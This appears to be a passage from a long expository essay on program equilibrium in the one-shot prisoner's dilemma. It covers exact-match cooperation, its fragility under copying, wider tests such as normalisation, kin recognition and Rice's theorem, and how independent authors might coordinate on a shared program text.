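With the standard payoffs, z gets 0 against x, and x gets 3. Two copies of z get 1 each.

A programmer can also build z directly, without self-reference. A program can contain a complete copy of another program's text, though not of its own, so z can store the full text of x and compare the opponent's text with it. It cooperates if they match and defects otherwise.

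Nakayama calls z self-sacrificing. The 1999 definition requires only that a program defect against itself and cooperate with some other program. A program that cooperates with everyone except its own copies would qualify, and Nakayama describes it as highly irrational. Nakayama's later paper, *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that the opponents with which the program cooperates must defect against it. Nakayama found it remarkable that an exact-match program entails the existence of such an altruist. The result is less strange than the word "altruist" makes it sound, because one unedited DATA line in Howard's program is enough to produce one.

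The later paper attributes the sacrifice to a limit on computation. If x could recognise every program that computes the same function as x, it would cooperate with z, and there would be no program to exploit. No algorithm can recognise all such programs, which also limits any attempt to widen the test.

The duplicate also shows that two programs can compute the same function but earn different payoffs. M is unexploitable in the sense that Barasz and colleagues define: no opponent defects against M while M cooperates. Its duplicate is exploitable, because it cooperates with M while M defects. A program's payoff depends both on how it responds to other programs' texts, which its function determines, and on how those programs respond to its own text.

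For the same reason, any edit to one player's copy of M ends mutual cooperation. If the edit leaves the function unchanged, that player gets 0, and if it turns M into another exact-match program, the player gets 1. A programmer who updates the stored description after every change therefore does better against the original than one who doesn't, because the update changes the program's behavior.

### How much cooperation survives copying

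Later work on program games usually starts by calling this equilibrium fragile. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls it "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". Cooper and colleagues call equilibria that compare texts extremely fragile, and imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version of the program. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gives the example of an added comment, and points out that an exact-match program in C++ and one in Python will always defect against each other. Tidying the code would not make those two texts match.

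Barasz and colleagues found that even the choice of numbering scheme can matter. When programs receive each other as Gödel numbers, their texts must first be converted into numbers, and there are many possible schemes for doing this. Two exact-match programs written with different schemes defect against each other, though the players may not have thought of the scheme as part of the program.

"Fragile" has no agreed formal meaning here. A Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody gain by switching programs, and a player who adds a space doesn't gain. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is an intuitive notion in this field. He said that a game theorist who visited the poster for his paper with Cooper and Conitzer found it strange that nobody had built robustness into a solution concept. Roughly, both players should still get a decent payoff after a harmless deviation, but it is hard to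 say which deviations are harmless. If a player's program cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, it isn't obvious how severely the other program should respond. An extra space is clearly harmless, yet M defects against a copy of itself with an extra space just as it does against a program that always defects.

A simple model of copying shows how much cooperation such edits can prevent. Suppose two players agree on an exact-match program of 500 characters with built-in self-reference, and each retypes it from the same printed page. Each character has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistyped. Suppose also that every mistake looks harmless, such as a misspelt word in a comment, so the program still runs and still checks whether the other program's text matches its own.

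The two texts match if all 1,000 typed characters are correct. (Both players could also make the same mistake in the same place, but this is too unlikely to matter.) The probability of a match is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The players get 2 each if the texts match and 1 each if they don't, so the expected payoff is

0.37 × 2 + 0.63 × 1 = 1.37.

On average there is one mistake in the two texts together, and this is enough to destroy nearly two-thirds of the gain from cooperation. In general, with n characters and an error rate of e per character, the texts match with probability (1 − e)²ⁿ, and the expected payoff is 1 plus that probability. For 500 characters:

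| Error rate per character | Probability that the texts match | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Shorter programs are more likely to match. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma has 44 characters, counting spaces. At a rate of one error per 1,000 characters, two typed copies match with probability 0.92. However, few mistakes in that program would be harmless, and a malformed program earns a very low payoff under Tennenholtz's rules.

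An error rate of 1 in 1,000 characters is closer to that of typing by hand than to that of copying a file, which computers do almost perfectly. Two copies are more likely to differ because someone deliberately edited one, a program reformatted the code, or the players have different versions. The model still applies if e is the chance that any of these changed a given character, although such changes tend to occur in groups rather than independently.

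With quoted self-reference, the same error rate spreads the payoffs differently. Suppose that 250 of the 500 characters are instructions and 250 are the stored description, and that no mistake stops the instructions from working. The texts still match with probability 0.37. But with probability about 0.21, one text is perfect and the other has mistakes only in its instructions, so the player with the perfect text gets 3 and the other gets 0. These games pay 3 in total instead of 2, which raises each player's expected payoff to 1.47. Each player also has about a 10% chance of getting 0, which can't happen with built-in self-reference.

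Copying errors make the players' programs match less often, but they don't remove the reason to try for M. In the model with built-in self-reference, a player who tries to type M gets 1.37 on average, while a player who submits an always-defect program gets 1. A player who aimed for any other text would match the other player's program less often.

The effect of a mistake also depends on when it enters the text. If the printed page already contains a harmless misprint and both players copy it faithfully, their texts are identical. With built-in self-reference, the players still cooperate. With quoted self-reference, a misprint in the instructions alone gives both players the self-sacrificing program, and both defect. Two players who copied the construction in Rubinstein's textbook word for word would also both defect, because of the slip in it.

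## How far the test can be widened beyond identical text

A player who wants to tolerate harmless edits can replace the test for identical text with a wider one. The wider test has to finish on every text, and every program it accepts has to cooperate in return.

One player can't widen the test alone. Suppose player 1 submits the exact-match program M, and player 2 a more tolerant program that cooperates with both M and copies of itself. M defects because player 2's program has a different text, so player 2 gets 0. Barasz and colleagues consider adding a list of acceptable texts to an exact-match program, and note that a careful programmer would list only programs that cooperate with the amended version. They still find the result brittle, because the programmer has to decide in advance which programs to trust. A general rule, unlike a list, can cover infinitely many texts, including ones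 the programmer has never seen.

### Comparing normalised text

A normaliser is a program that converts texts to a standard form. It might delete comments, reduce every run of spaces to one space, and rename the variables v1, v2, v3 and so on in order of appearance. A program can then compare standard forms:

`if normal(opponent_text) == normal(MY_PROGRAM) then cooperate else defect`

Suppose both players plan to submit this line, but player 2 adds a second space after `then`. Each program normalises both texts before comparing them, which removes the extra space, so the programs cooperate and each player gets 2. Both versions now compute the same function, which they did not under exact matching. They cooperate with every text that has their shared standard form and defect against all others.

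Renaming is the hardest of these steps, because the same name can refer to different variables in different parts of a program, and a badly written normaliser could confuse them. Two expressions are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of variables that the expressions themselves introduce. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (2021) presents an algorithm that finds all the alpha-equivalent parts of a program, which helps a compiler avoid computing the same thing twice. It gives each part a hash, a number calculated from the part's content, so that alpha-equivalent parts get the same hash. Parts that are not alpha-equivalent can also share a hash by accident, but the upper limit on the probability of this falls exponentially as hashes get longer. Shared hashes are a greater risk in a program game than in a compiler, because an opponent has a reason to search for a defecting program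 with a matching hash. Comparing the full standard forms avoids this risk.

A normaliser ignores only the differences its author anticipated. The one described above ignores extra spaces, comments and new variable names, but not reordered lines. It also treats "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if different, defect, else cooperate" as different. Its author could add rules for both cases. The C++ and Python programs in Critch's example would be harder to match, because the normaliser would have to translate both into a common language.

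The comparison is safe if the normaliser removes only differences that don't affect how a program runs. An opponent with the same standard form then follows the same rule, and so cooperates. A normaliser that removes too much makes the program exploitable. In Python, for example, the indentation of a line determines whether it belongs to the `if` above it:

```
action = "cooperate"
if normal(opponent_text) != normal(MY_PROGRAM):
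    matched = False
    action = "defect"
```

Suppose the normaliser deletes the spaces at the start of each line. An opponent can then submit the same program with its last line moved to the left margin. That line now runs in every match, so the opponent always defects. The two texts still have the same standard form, so the original program cooperates and its player gets 0.

Text inside quotation marks needs similar care, because its spaces can matter. Suppose Howard's BASIC program normalised its opponent's instructions but not the DATA lines. If the programmer added a space to an instruction, the original would then cooperate with the edited version instead of exploiting it, even if the programmer forgot to update the stored description. But adding a space to the stored description would still produce a separate clique.

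Two copies of a normalising program form a non-strict equilibrium. This does no harm, because every text a player can switch to without loss also cooperates.

### Comparing only the relevant subroutine

Normalising still requires the whole program to match, even if it does much more than play the prisoner's dilemma. Howard suggested a program that looks for the subroutine its opponent uses to play the game, and cooperates if that subroutine is identical to its own. (A subroutine is a section of a program that other sections can call.) The two programs could differ in every other way. They could even keep records of earlier games, as long as they didn't consult them when playing the prisoner's dilemma. Howard compared this to two individuals with the same gene for playing the game.

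Howard's proposal forgives any edit outside the subroutine. An extra space inside it still ends cooperation, unless the program also normalises the text.

Whether the proposal is safe depends on how the program identifies the subroutine. The easiest method is to search the opponent's text for it. Suppose the subroutine is called `pd_move`, and an opponent submits this program:

```
subroutine pd_move:
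    (an exact copy of the other player's subroutine)

main program:
    defect
```

The opponent's text contains `pd_move`, but its main program never calls it. A program that only searches for the subroutine cooperates, so its player gets 0 and the opponent gets 3. Green-beard altruism in biology has the same weakness, because an organism can carry the marker without being altruistic.

Howard's version avoids this trap, because it asks which subroutine the opponent uses and not which ones it contains. But an opponent can use the right subroutine and still defect:

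- The main program can call `pd_move` and then do the opposite of what it returns.
- If `pd_move` calls another subroutine to compare texts, the opponent can rewrite that other subroutine so that it always reports a difference. The copy of `pd_move` is then identical to the original, but it always defects.

A program also can't always determine which subroutine its opponent will use. The opponent's main program might run a long calculation and call `pd_move` only if the result is even, and no algorithm can predict the results of all such calculations.

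The rules of the game can close these gaps. Suppose every player submits a file with a separate section for each game, and the computer runs only the section for the prisoner's dilemma, without access to the rest of the file. Two identical sections then follow the same rule, so no opponent can exploit a program that compares sections. But the section is now effectively the whole program, so the test is still an exact match, although of a shorter text that is more likely to be copied without changes.

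### Nakayama's kin-recognising program

Nakayama's kin-recognising program compares whole programs but ignores certain redundant instructions at the end. In this model, a program is a list of instructions, without spaces or comments. Nakayama starts with a finite set of redundant instructions, here called fillers, that affect neither the result nor any other instruction. For example, a filler might copy a memory cell onto itself. Adding fillers to the end of a program, in any order and with repeats allowed, produces a descendant of that program.

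If there are two filler instructions to choose from, a program has 2 descendants with one added instruction, 4 with two, and 2ⁿ with n. This makes 2,046 descendants with up to ten added instructions, and infinitely many in total.

A program's ancestor is what remains after removing all the fillers from its end. Two programs are kin if they have the same ancestor. In the table, f and g are fillers, and A is a program that doesn't end in a filler:

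| Program | Ancestor | Kin to A? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A, f | A | Yes |
| A, g, g, f | A | Yes |
| f, A | f, A | No |
| A with two of its instructions swapped | The swapped version | No |

A relation between programs is decidable if there is an algorithm that always finishes and correctly tells whether the relation holds between any two programs. Kinship is decidable because an algorithm can strip the fillers from the end of both programs and compare what remains, which is in effect a very simple form of normalisation. Nakayama's proof uses Gödel numbers. An ancestor's number is never larger than its descendant's, so a search for a common ancestor can stop at the smaller of the two programs' numbers.

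The recursion theorem then yields the program:

1. Let F(p, y) be "cooperate" if p and y are kin and "defect" otherwise. Since kinship is decidable, an algorithm can compute F.
2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program K such that K(y) = F(K, y) for every y.
3. K therefore cooperates with its own kin and defects against all other programs.

If the set of fillers is empty, a program's only kin is itself, and K is an exact-match program.

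It remains to show that K's kin cooperate with K and with each other. Let Y be any program that is kin to K:

1. Y and K have the same ancestor and differ only in their fillers, which change nothing. Y therefore computes the same function as K, and cooperates with exactly those programs that are kin to K.
2. Since Y and K have the same ancestor, the programs that are kin to K are also the programs that are kin to Y.
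3. Y therefore cooperates with its own kin, which include K, copies of Y, and every other member of the family.

Any two members of the family earn 2 each. All of them defect against outsiders, so an outsider earns at most 1 against any of them. No opponent can exploit K, because every program that K cooperates with also cooperates with K.

Decidability alone would not make K safe. In the later paper, Nakayama shows that for any decidable relation, some program cooperates with exactly those opponents that stand in that relation to it. One such program cooperates with every text of the same length as its own. An always-defect program padded to that length earns 3 against it. Kinship is safe because relatives also compute the same function. Nakayama therefore allows descendants other than programs with fillers at the end, provided they compute the same function as their ancestor and meet a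 few conditions that keep kinship decidable.

Kin recognition ignores any number of fillers, but only at the end of a program. Suppose a player puts an equally redundant filler at the start of K, and call the result Z. Z computes the same function as K, so it cooperates with K and all of K's kin. But Z has a different ancestor, so they all defect against it. Z also defects against its own copies, because K defects against Z. Every exact-match program likewise exploits a functional duplicate of itself, but Z is worse off than that duplicate because an infinite family of programs exploits it instead of just one.

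The kin-recognising program's test can always be widened further, although Nakayama describes the program as one of the "logically maximal" extensions of exact matching. Adding another redundant instruction to the set of fillers, or ignoring variable names as well as fillers, produces larger families and keeps kinship decidable and safe.

### Rice's theorem

An ideal test would accept every opponent that computes the same function, so K would cooperate with Z. Nakayama shows that no program can apply this test, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

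A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the function the program computes. "Always defects" is semantic, but "contains a comment" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Computing the same function as a given program X is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it. Suppose that X always outputs an action. The argument for this case is short:

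1. Suppose an algorithm T could decide, for every program, whether it computes the same function as X.
2. Take any program A and any input i. Write a new program that first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then does whatever X would do.
3. If A halts on i, the new program computes the same function as X. If A runs forever, the new program never outputs an action, so it doesn't compute the same function.
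4. T's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether A halts on i. But no algorithm can decide this for every A and i, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. So T can't exist.

If X cooperated with exactly those opponents that compute the same function as X, then X itself would be the impossible algorithm T.

The result still holds if only programs that always halt are admitted, as many program games require. A different choice of program in step 2 shows this. The new program runs A on i for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters. If A has not halted by then, the new program does what X would do. If A has halted, it does the opposite. The new program therefore always outputs an action. If A never halts on i, the new program computes the same function as X. If A halts after, say, 1,000 steps, the new program acts differently from X against every opponent with at least 1,000 characters.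 An algorithm that could decide whether two always-halting programs compute the same function would therefore still determine whether A halts on i.

Testing two programs that always halt can reveal a difference between them but can't confirm that there is none. An algorithm could run both programs against one opponent after another, and it would eventually find any difference. If the programs compute the same function, the search never ends, so the player never gets the confirmation it needs to cooperate.

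### Recognising every kin-recognising program

Kin-recognising programs with different ancestors defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule. Nakayama proposed that they might cooperate more widely if they could recognise all kin-recognising programs, whatever their ancestors, but concluded that no algorithm can recognise them all.

Nakayama derives this conclusion from Rice's theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply directly, because being a kin-recognising program is not a semantic property. K and Z compute the same function, but only K is a kin-recognising program, since Z defects against its own copies.

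The conclusion that no algorithm can recognise all kin-recognising programs is still correct, and the argument about always-halting programs can be adapted to prove it. For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that runs A on i for one step per character in the opponent's text. If A hasn't halted by then, the new program cooperates with its kin and defects against other programs. If A has halted, the new program does the reverse. The new program is therefore kin-recognising if and only if A never halts on i, so an algorithm that could recognise all kin-recognising programs would solve the halting problem.

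Even a perfect detector of kin-recognising programs would not help a player who used it alone. A program that cooperated with every kin-recognising program would cooperate with members of many families, so it would not itself be a kin-recognising program. It would belong to none of those families, and all their members would defect against it. The families could cooperate with each other only if their members adopted a wider rule together.

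### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program in a general-purpose language, but players may not need one. Meyer and Ritchie point out in *The complexity of loop programs* that algorithms may still solve the most important cases of an undecidable problem.

One option is a test that accepts some equivalent programs and rejects everything else. A careful normaliser and Nakayama's kinship test both work this way. They sometimes reject a program that would have been safe to accept, but they never accept one that defects. With the standard payoffs, either mistake can lower a player's payoff by 1. If two programs wrongly reject each other, each player gets 1 instead of 2, and a player whose program wrongly accepts a defector gets 0 instead of 1. But a wrong acceptance gives the opponent 3 instead of 1, so the opponent has a reason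 to look for ways to cause one. No test of this kind can accept every equivalent program, because it would then decide program equivalence, which is undecidable.

Players can also limit the set of programs. Duclaux and colleagues assume a finite set that both players know, in which every program halts against every other. With n programs, n² runs show how each program acts against every member of the set. Two programs are equivalent within the set if they act the same way against all its members. Limiting the length of programs also makes the set finite, but it can still be far too large to search. With 100 different characters, there are 10⁴⁰ possible texts of 20 characters. If every program has the same time limit, a program can't run many others that may each take that long.

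A third option is a simpler programming language. In a loop program, the number of times each loop repeats is set before the loop starts, so every program halts. An algorithm can decide whether two loop programs compute the same function if neither has nested loops, but *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) reports that no algorithm can do so when programs may contain one loop inside another. Even without nested loops, *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence* (Hunt, Constable and Sahni, 1980) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

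### Conditions on actions instead of texts

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge designed a restricted language for program games. They wanted a player to be able to cooperate if the opponent's program had the same meaning as its own, but they considered comparing meanings directly unrealistic, so they let strategies refer to the players' actions instead. Their approach draws on model checking, a technique for automatically checking whether a system, typically one with finitely many states, satisfies a logical formula.

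A strategy in this language is a decision tree. At each fork, the player takes one branch if a condition holds and the other if it doesn't. The basic conditions have the form "player i takes action a", and players can combine them using "and", "or" and "not". Conditions can refer to the player's own actions and, in a game with several rounds, to earlier or later rounds. For example, a strategy can defect if the opponent defects in any round, past, present or future.

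A strategy for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma needs only a condition for cooperating. The natural replacement for exact matching is "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates".

Two such strategies can't run like ordinary programs, since each would have to wait for the other's action. Van der Hoek and colleagues instead look for coherent outcomes. An outcome is coherent if every player's action agrees with that player's own condition. Payoffs play no part in the definition. The number of coherent outcomes depends on the conditions:

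| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always cooperates) | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 defects | None |
| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | All four |

Under this approach, any edit that preserves a condition's logical meaning leaves the coherent outcomes unchanged. For example, player 2 could replace "player 1 cooperates" with "it is not true that player 1 does not cooperate", which holds in exactly the same outcomes. Cooperating if and only if the other player does is also safe, because a player who follows this strategy never cooperates with a defector in a coherent outcome.

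Van der Hoek and colleagues describe this strategy as a straightforward encoding of Tennenholtz's program, but the two play differently against a program that always cooperates. Tennenholtz's program defects and earns 3, while the new strategy cooperates and earns 2.

The same method works for larger groups. Suppose five players vote, and each votes yes if and only if a majority votes yes. The only coherent outcomes are five yes votes or five no votes. Now suppose three players keep this condition, while the other two vote yes if and only if everyone does. Both unanimous outcomes remain coherent, but so does a third, in which only the three majority voters vote yes.

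The paper proves that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, either directly or through other decisions. This covers all strategies whose conditions refer only to earlier rounds, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have one coherent outcome, in which they always cooperate. The rule that was meant to replace exact matching is to cooperate if and only if the other player does in the same round. The result doesn't cover two players who both follow this rule, because each decision depends on the other.

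The approach can also require a lot of computation. It is easy to check whether a given outcome is coherent, but deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. The proof converts a logical formula into a game. For each variable, one player sets it to true or false, and an extra player has a condition that contradicts itself unless the formula is true. The game therefore has a coherent outcome if and only if some choice of values makes the formula true, and deciding that is known to be NP-complete. The amount of computation is not a concern in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which has only four outcomes to check.

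A more serious problem is that the submitted strategies may not determine what the players do. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several coherent outcomes or none, so the approach doesn't give an algorithm for choosing actions. Van der Hoek and colleagues had already argued that this need not count against their approach, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria, or none, without making Nash equilibrium a bad concept. The comparison is not very convincing, because when a game has several Nash equilibria, the strategies the players choose still determine the result. Under van der Hoek and colleagues' approach, it may be unclear whether the players cooperate even after they have submitted their strategies.

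The paper's comparison with logic programming leads to the same difficulty. Logic programs consist of if-then rules. Answer set semantics, a standard way to interpret them, accepts a statement only if there is a necessary reason to accept it. When two players each cooperate if and only if the other does, this interpretation leaves both players' actions undefined. Van der Hoek and colleagues recover their coherent outcomes by adding a rule that every player takes exactly one action in each round, but mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy that rule.

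A referee could settle this with two more rules. If there are several coherent outcomes, the referee selects the one with the highest total payoff, and if there are none, both players defect. Two players who each cooperate if and only if the other does would then cooperate and earn 2 each. This would be an equilibrium, because if one of them switched to any other condition, both would still take the same action, so the player who switched would earn at most 2. Cooperation would survive any logically equivalent rewriting of the conditions, but it would depend on the referee's rule for choosing between outcomes. Two exact-match programs don't need such a rule.

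## Why independent authors do not settle on the same text

There is no doubt about what two exact-match programs will do, but it is unclear how two authors would come to submit identical texts. The wider tests have a similar problem, because players who normalise texts need the same normaliser, and players who recognise kin need the same ancestor.

The history of the idea suggests that authors rarely write the same text by chance. Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all wrote the same rule, but Howard used BASIC, Rubinstein used English and Tennenholtz used a purpose-built language. Tennenholtz's paper contains two versions, an informal one that compares `my-program` with `the-other-player-program` and a formal one that compares `P1` with `P2`. When van der Hoek and colleagues presented Tennenholtz's program again, they named the variables `HisProgram` and `MyProgram` and added `END-IF` at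 the end. Even if one computer could run all these texts, any two of them would defect against each other.

### A coordination game over texts

There are infinitely many exact-match programs, and two copies of any one of them are in equilibrium. Suppose both players have decided to submit an exact-match program and only have to choose which one. They get 2 each if they choose the same text and 1 each if they don't. This is a pure coordination game, in which both players want the same outcome. A player has no reason to prefer one text over another without some idea of what the other player will submit.

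If each player picks at random from k equally likely texts, they match with probability 1/k. The expected payoff is

2 × 1/k + 1 × (1 − 1/k) = 1 + 1/k.

This random choice is itself an equilibrium. Against an opponent who picks this way, a player averages 1 + 1/k by submitting any of the k texts and gets at most 1 by submitting any other program, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

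The number of possible texts doubles with each yes-or-no choice an author makes. Even in a one-line program, an author chooses whether to test for equality or difference, put spaces around the equals sign, use capitals, and end with a semicolon. Twenty such choices give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 texts. If all are equally likely, the expected payoff is about 1.000001.

Real authors share habits, so some texts are more likely than others. Suppose a share p₁ of authors would write text 1, a share p₂ would write text 2, and so on. Two independent authors both write text 1 with probability p₁², both write text 2 with probability p₂², and so on. The probability of a match is therefore the sum of the squared shares. If there are three texts with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability of a match is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

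Even authors with similar habits are unlikely to write the same text. Suppose each of the twenty choices has two options, and 90% of authors pick the same one, independently of their other choices. Two authors then agree on any one choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but on all twenty with probability 0.82²⁰, or about 0.02.

If n players must all submit the same text, the probability of a match is the sum of the nth powers of the texts' shares. For k equally likely texts, this is 1/kⁿ⁻¹.

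| How authors choose | Two players match | Three players match | Five players match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts, 50% each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Ten texts, 10% each | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Two texts, 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Twenty choices, each 90% to 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |

These figures assume that all the authors come from the same community. If player 1's community has shares p₁, p₂, … and player 2's has shares q₁, q₂, …, the match probability is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …. If each community has a single standard text but the two texts differ, their programs never match.

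A player who knows the shares can improve the chance of a match by submitting the most common text. In the example with twenty choices, that text has a share of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so submitting it raises the probability of a match from 0.02 to 0.12. If the other player reasons the same way, their texts are certain to match.

### Focal texts

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Such an option usually stands out in some way. An exact-match text might stand out because it is the shortest, the first published, or the most often quoted, but each of these criteria is less definite than it sounds.

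Two players who both follow the rule "submit the shortest text" may still submit different texts. The shortest text depends on the language, and there may be more than one. In Tennenholtz's language, a program that tests `P1 = P2` is exactly as long as one that tests `P2 = P1`, and the two programs defect against each other. An alphabetical rule would break the tie, but only if both players thought of it. In a general-purpose language, someone may also find a shorter text at any time. Oesterheld notes that writing short quines has become a common challenge among programmers. If someone finds a shorter text after one player submits but before the other does, the players will submit different texts even though both follow the rule.

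The first published text could be Howard's 1988 listing, unless McAfee's unpublished 1984 paper counts. A player who chooses Howard's listing still has to copy it from a printed page, where two DATA lines split the word "Program" with a hyphen at the end of a line. A typist who kept those hyphens would change the stored description but not the instructions, so the resulting program would defect against its own copies.

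Players also can't settle on a text by choosing the most quoted one. Writers tend to restate a program instead of copying it, so the same rule appears in many different wordings. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) presents McAfee's program as a single line of pseudocode, while Oesterheld presents it as four numbered lines under the name "Cooperate with Copies".

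Even a well-defined criterion works only if both players use it. If one player looks for the shortest text and the other for the first published, both have reasoned sensibly but each gets 1. The criterion needs to be what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. According to Koessler's survey *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* (2000), coordination often requires common knowledge, which particular advertisements or leadership can create. A focal text therefore works best when somebody has already drawn everyone's attention to it.

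### Talking beforehand

The simplest way for two authors to submit the same program is to talk to each other first. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a player who announces a program and asks the other player, who agrees, to submit the same one. Oesterheld thought that matching would be very difficult without such talk if people wrote their programs at different times, especially if the programs did more than play the prisoner's dilemma.

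The players have no reason to break this agreement, because two copies of M form an equilibrium. A promise to cooperate in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is much less credible, because a player who believes the other's promise gains by defecting.

Talk doesn't guarantee a good result, because players can ignore what they hear. If each expects the other to ignore all messages, neither loses by doing the same. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, proves that players can't get stuck in this way under certain conditions:

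- The game has two players and finitely many actions, and one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair.
- Before acting, the players exchange a single round of free messages of unlimited length.
- Both players' strategies are computable.
- Each player allows for a small chance that the other plays some unintended strategy. The probabilities of these mistakes are computable and cover a large enough set of strategies.

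If the chance of a mistake is small enough, every equilibrium gives the players the best pair of payoffs.

The proof constructs a strategy that can credibly signal that it will cooperate. The strategy works through a list of uncooperative strategies until the combined probability of those remaining is less than, say, 1/99 of its own. It computes the message that each of the strategies it has covered would send, sends a different message, and then cooperates whatever it receives. By Bayes' rule, a player who sees this message can be more than 99% sure that the sender will cooperate. A result closely related to the recursion theorem allows the strategy to take account of its own probability.

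Choosing from a finite list of exact-match texts satisfies Anderlini's definition, since both players prefer 2 each to 1 each. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't satisfy it, because a player could get 3, and Anderlini states that the result doesn't apply there. Messages in this model need not be truthful about the sender, whereas each machine in McAfee's and Howard's games must disclose its real text. The theorem is of limited help to people who write exact-match programs, because it assumes that they already share a list of texts and describes players in equilibrium without explaining how they got there.

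### Publishing first and following a standard

Player 1 can also publish a text, M, for player 2 to copy. Player 1 doesn't have to make a binding commitment, because once player 2 has submitted a copy of M, player 1 does best by submitting M as well. But player 2 must receive the text exactly, and both must know who publishes and who copies. If both publish at the same time and each then copies the other, their texts differ again. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to keep their own text or switch, they match half the time and get an average payoff of 1.5.

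A player who can publish first and can't change the program afterwards doesn't need exact matching. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, such a player could publish a program that runs the other player's program and copies its action. The second player would then do best to submit a program that cooperates, whatever its exact text.

In a larger group, a tournament organiser or a standards body could publish one official text. The standard would have to fix everything that a text comparison can detect, including the programming language. If it offered one version in C++ and another in Python, the two languages in Critch's example, it would create two cliques. It would also have to specify the invisible characters that end each line, because Windows and Linux traditionally use different ones, so the same listing saved on two computers can produce two texts. Everyone would also have to follow the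 same standard. If two rival standards each attracted half the players, players would match only half the time.

### Why not sign a contract?

If players can agree on a text, they could perhaps sign a contract to cooperate instead. Program games would then add little to an ordinary agreement.

A contract to cooperate needs a court that can find out what each player did and penalize defection. With the standard payoffs, the penalty must exceed 1 to outweigh the gain from defecting against a cooperator. An agreement to submit M needs no penalty, because neither player wants to break it.

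However, the program game already assumes a lot of enforcement. Someone must give each program the text that the other player actually submitted, and each player must then take the action that their program outputs. Tennenholtz notes that the computer need not execute the selected strategies itself. If it doesn't, something else must hold the players to them. A player who could read the output "cooperate" and then defect would be back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

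The objection is therefore strong wherever players have a court they both trust, but weaker where they can make conditional commitments without such a court. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two possible cases of the latter: blockchain contracts whose transactions depend on other people's contracts, and national climate laws that take effect depending on the terms of other countries' laws. The objection doesn't apply to players who can't communicate, since they can't sign a contract either, but they are also the least likely to submit the same text.

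### Conflict over which program to share

So far the players have cared only about matching. Tennenholtz's Theorem 2 extends exact matching to other outcomes, which means the players can also disagree about which outcome to choose. The program's text includes the agreed outcome, so each division of the payoffs needs its own program.

Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the standard payoffs, the player who always cooperates gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and the other gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Let F₁ and F₂ be the programs for the versions of this equilibrium that favour player 1 and player 2, and let E be the program for full mutual cooperation. Each of the three defects if the other player's program text differs from its own.

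| Player 1's program | Player 2 submits F₁ | Player 2 submits E | Player 2 submits F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F₁** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **E** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **F₂** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 2.4 |

Every matching pair is an equilibrium, but player 1 prefers F₁ and player 2 prefers F₂. E is a natural focal point because it treats the players equally, but a player who hopes for more may still submit another program. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit E with probability 0.55 and F₁ with probability 0.45. Submitting E gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.55, and submitting F₁ gives 1 + 0.45 × 1.4 = 1.63. If player 2 reasons the same way about F₂, the players submit F₁ and F₂, which don't match, and get 1 each.

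When interests conflict, a player who can publish a program first and commit to it can also choose one that leaves the other barely better off than under mutual defection. For example, player 1 could publish a program that, if both players submit it, makes player 2 always cooperate and player 1 cooperate 51% of the time. If player 2 copied it, player 1 would get 2.49 and player 2 would get 1.02. Player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. If player 1 could not commit, player 2 could publish a rival program, and the players would be bargaining. Koessler's survey finds that common knowledge, which is useful for pure coordination, can be harmful when interests conflict.

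Even players who agree on an outcome may write it differently. Tennenholtz notes that computers store probabilities such as 1/3 with limited precision, so if someone is to cooperate with that probability, the players must decide how many digits to write. In some games, several punishments hold a player to the same minimax payoff. Tennenholtz's program uses an arbitrary one, and players who choose different punishments will have different texts.

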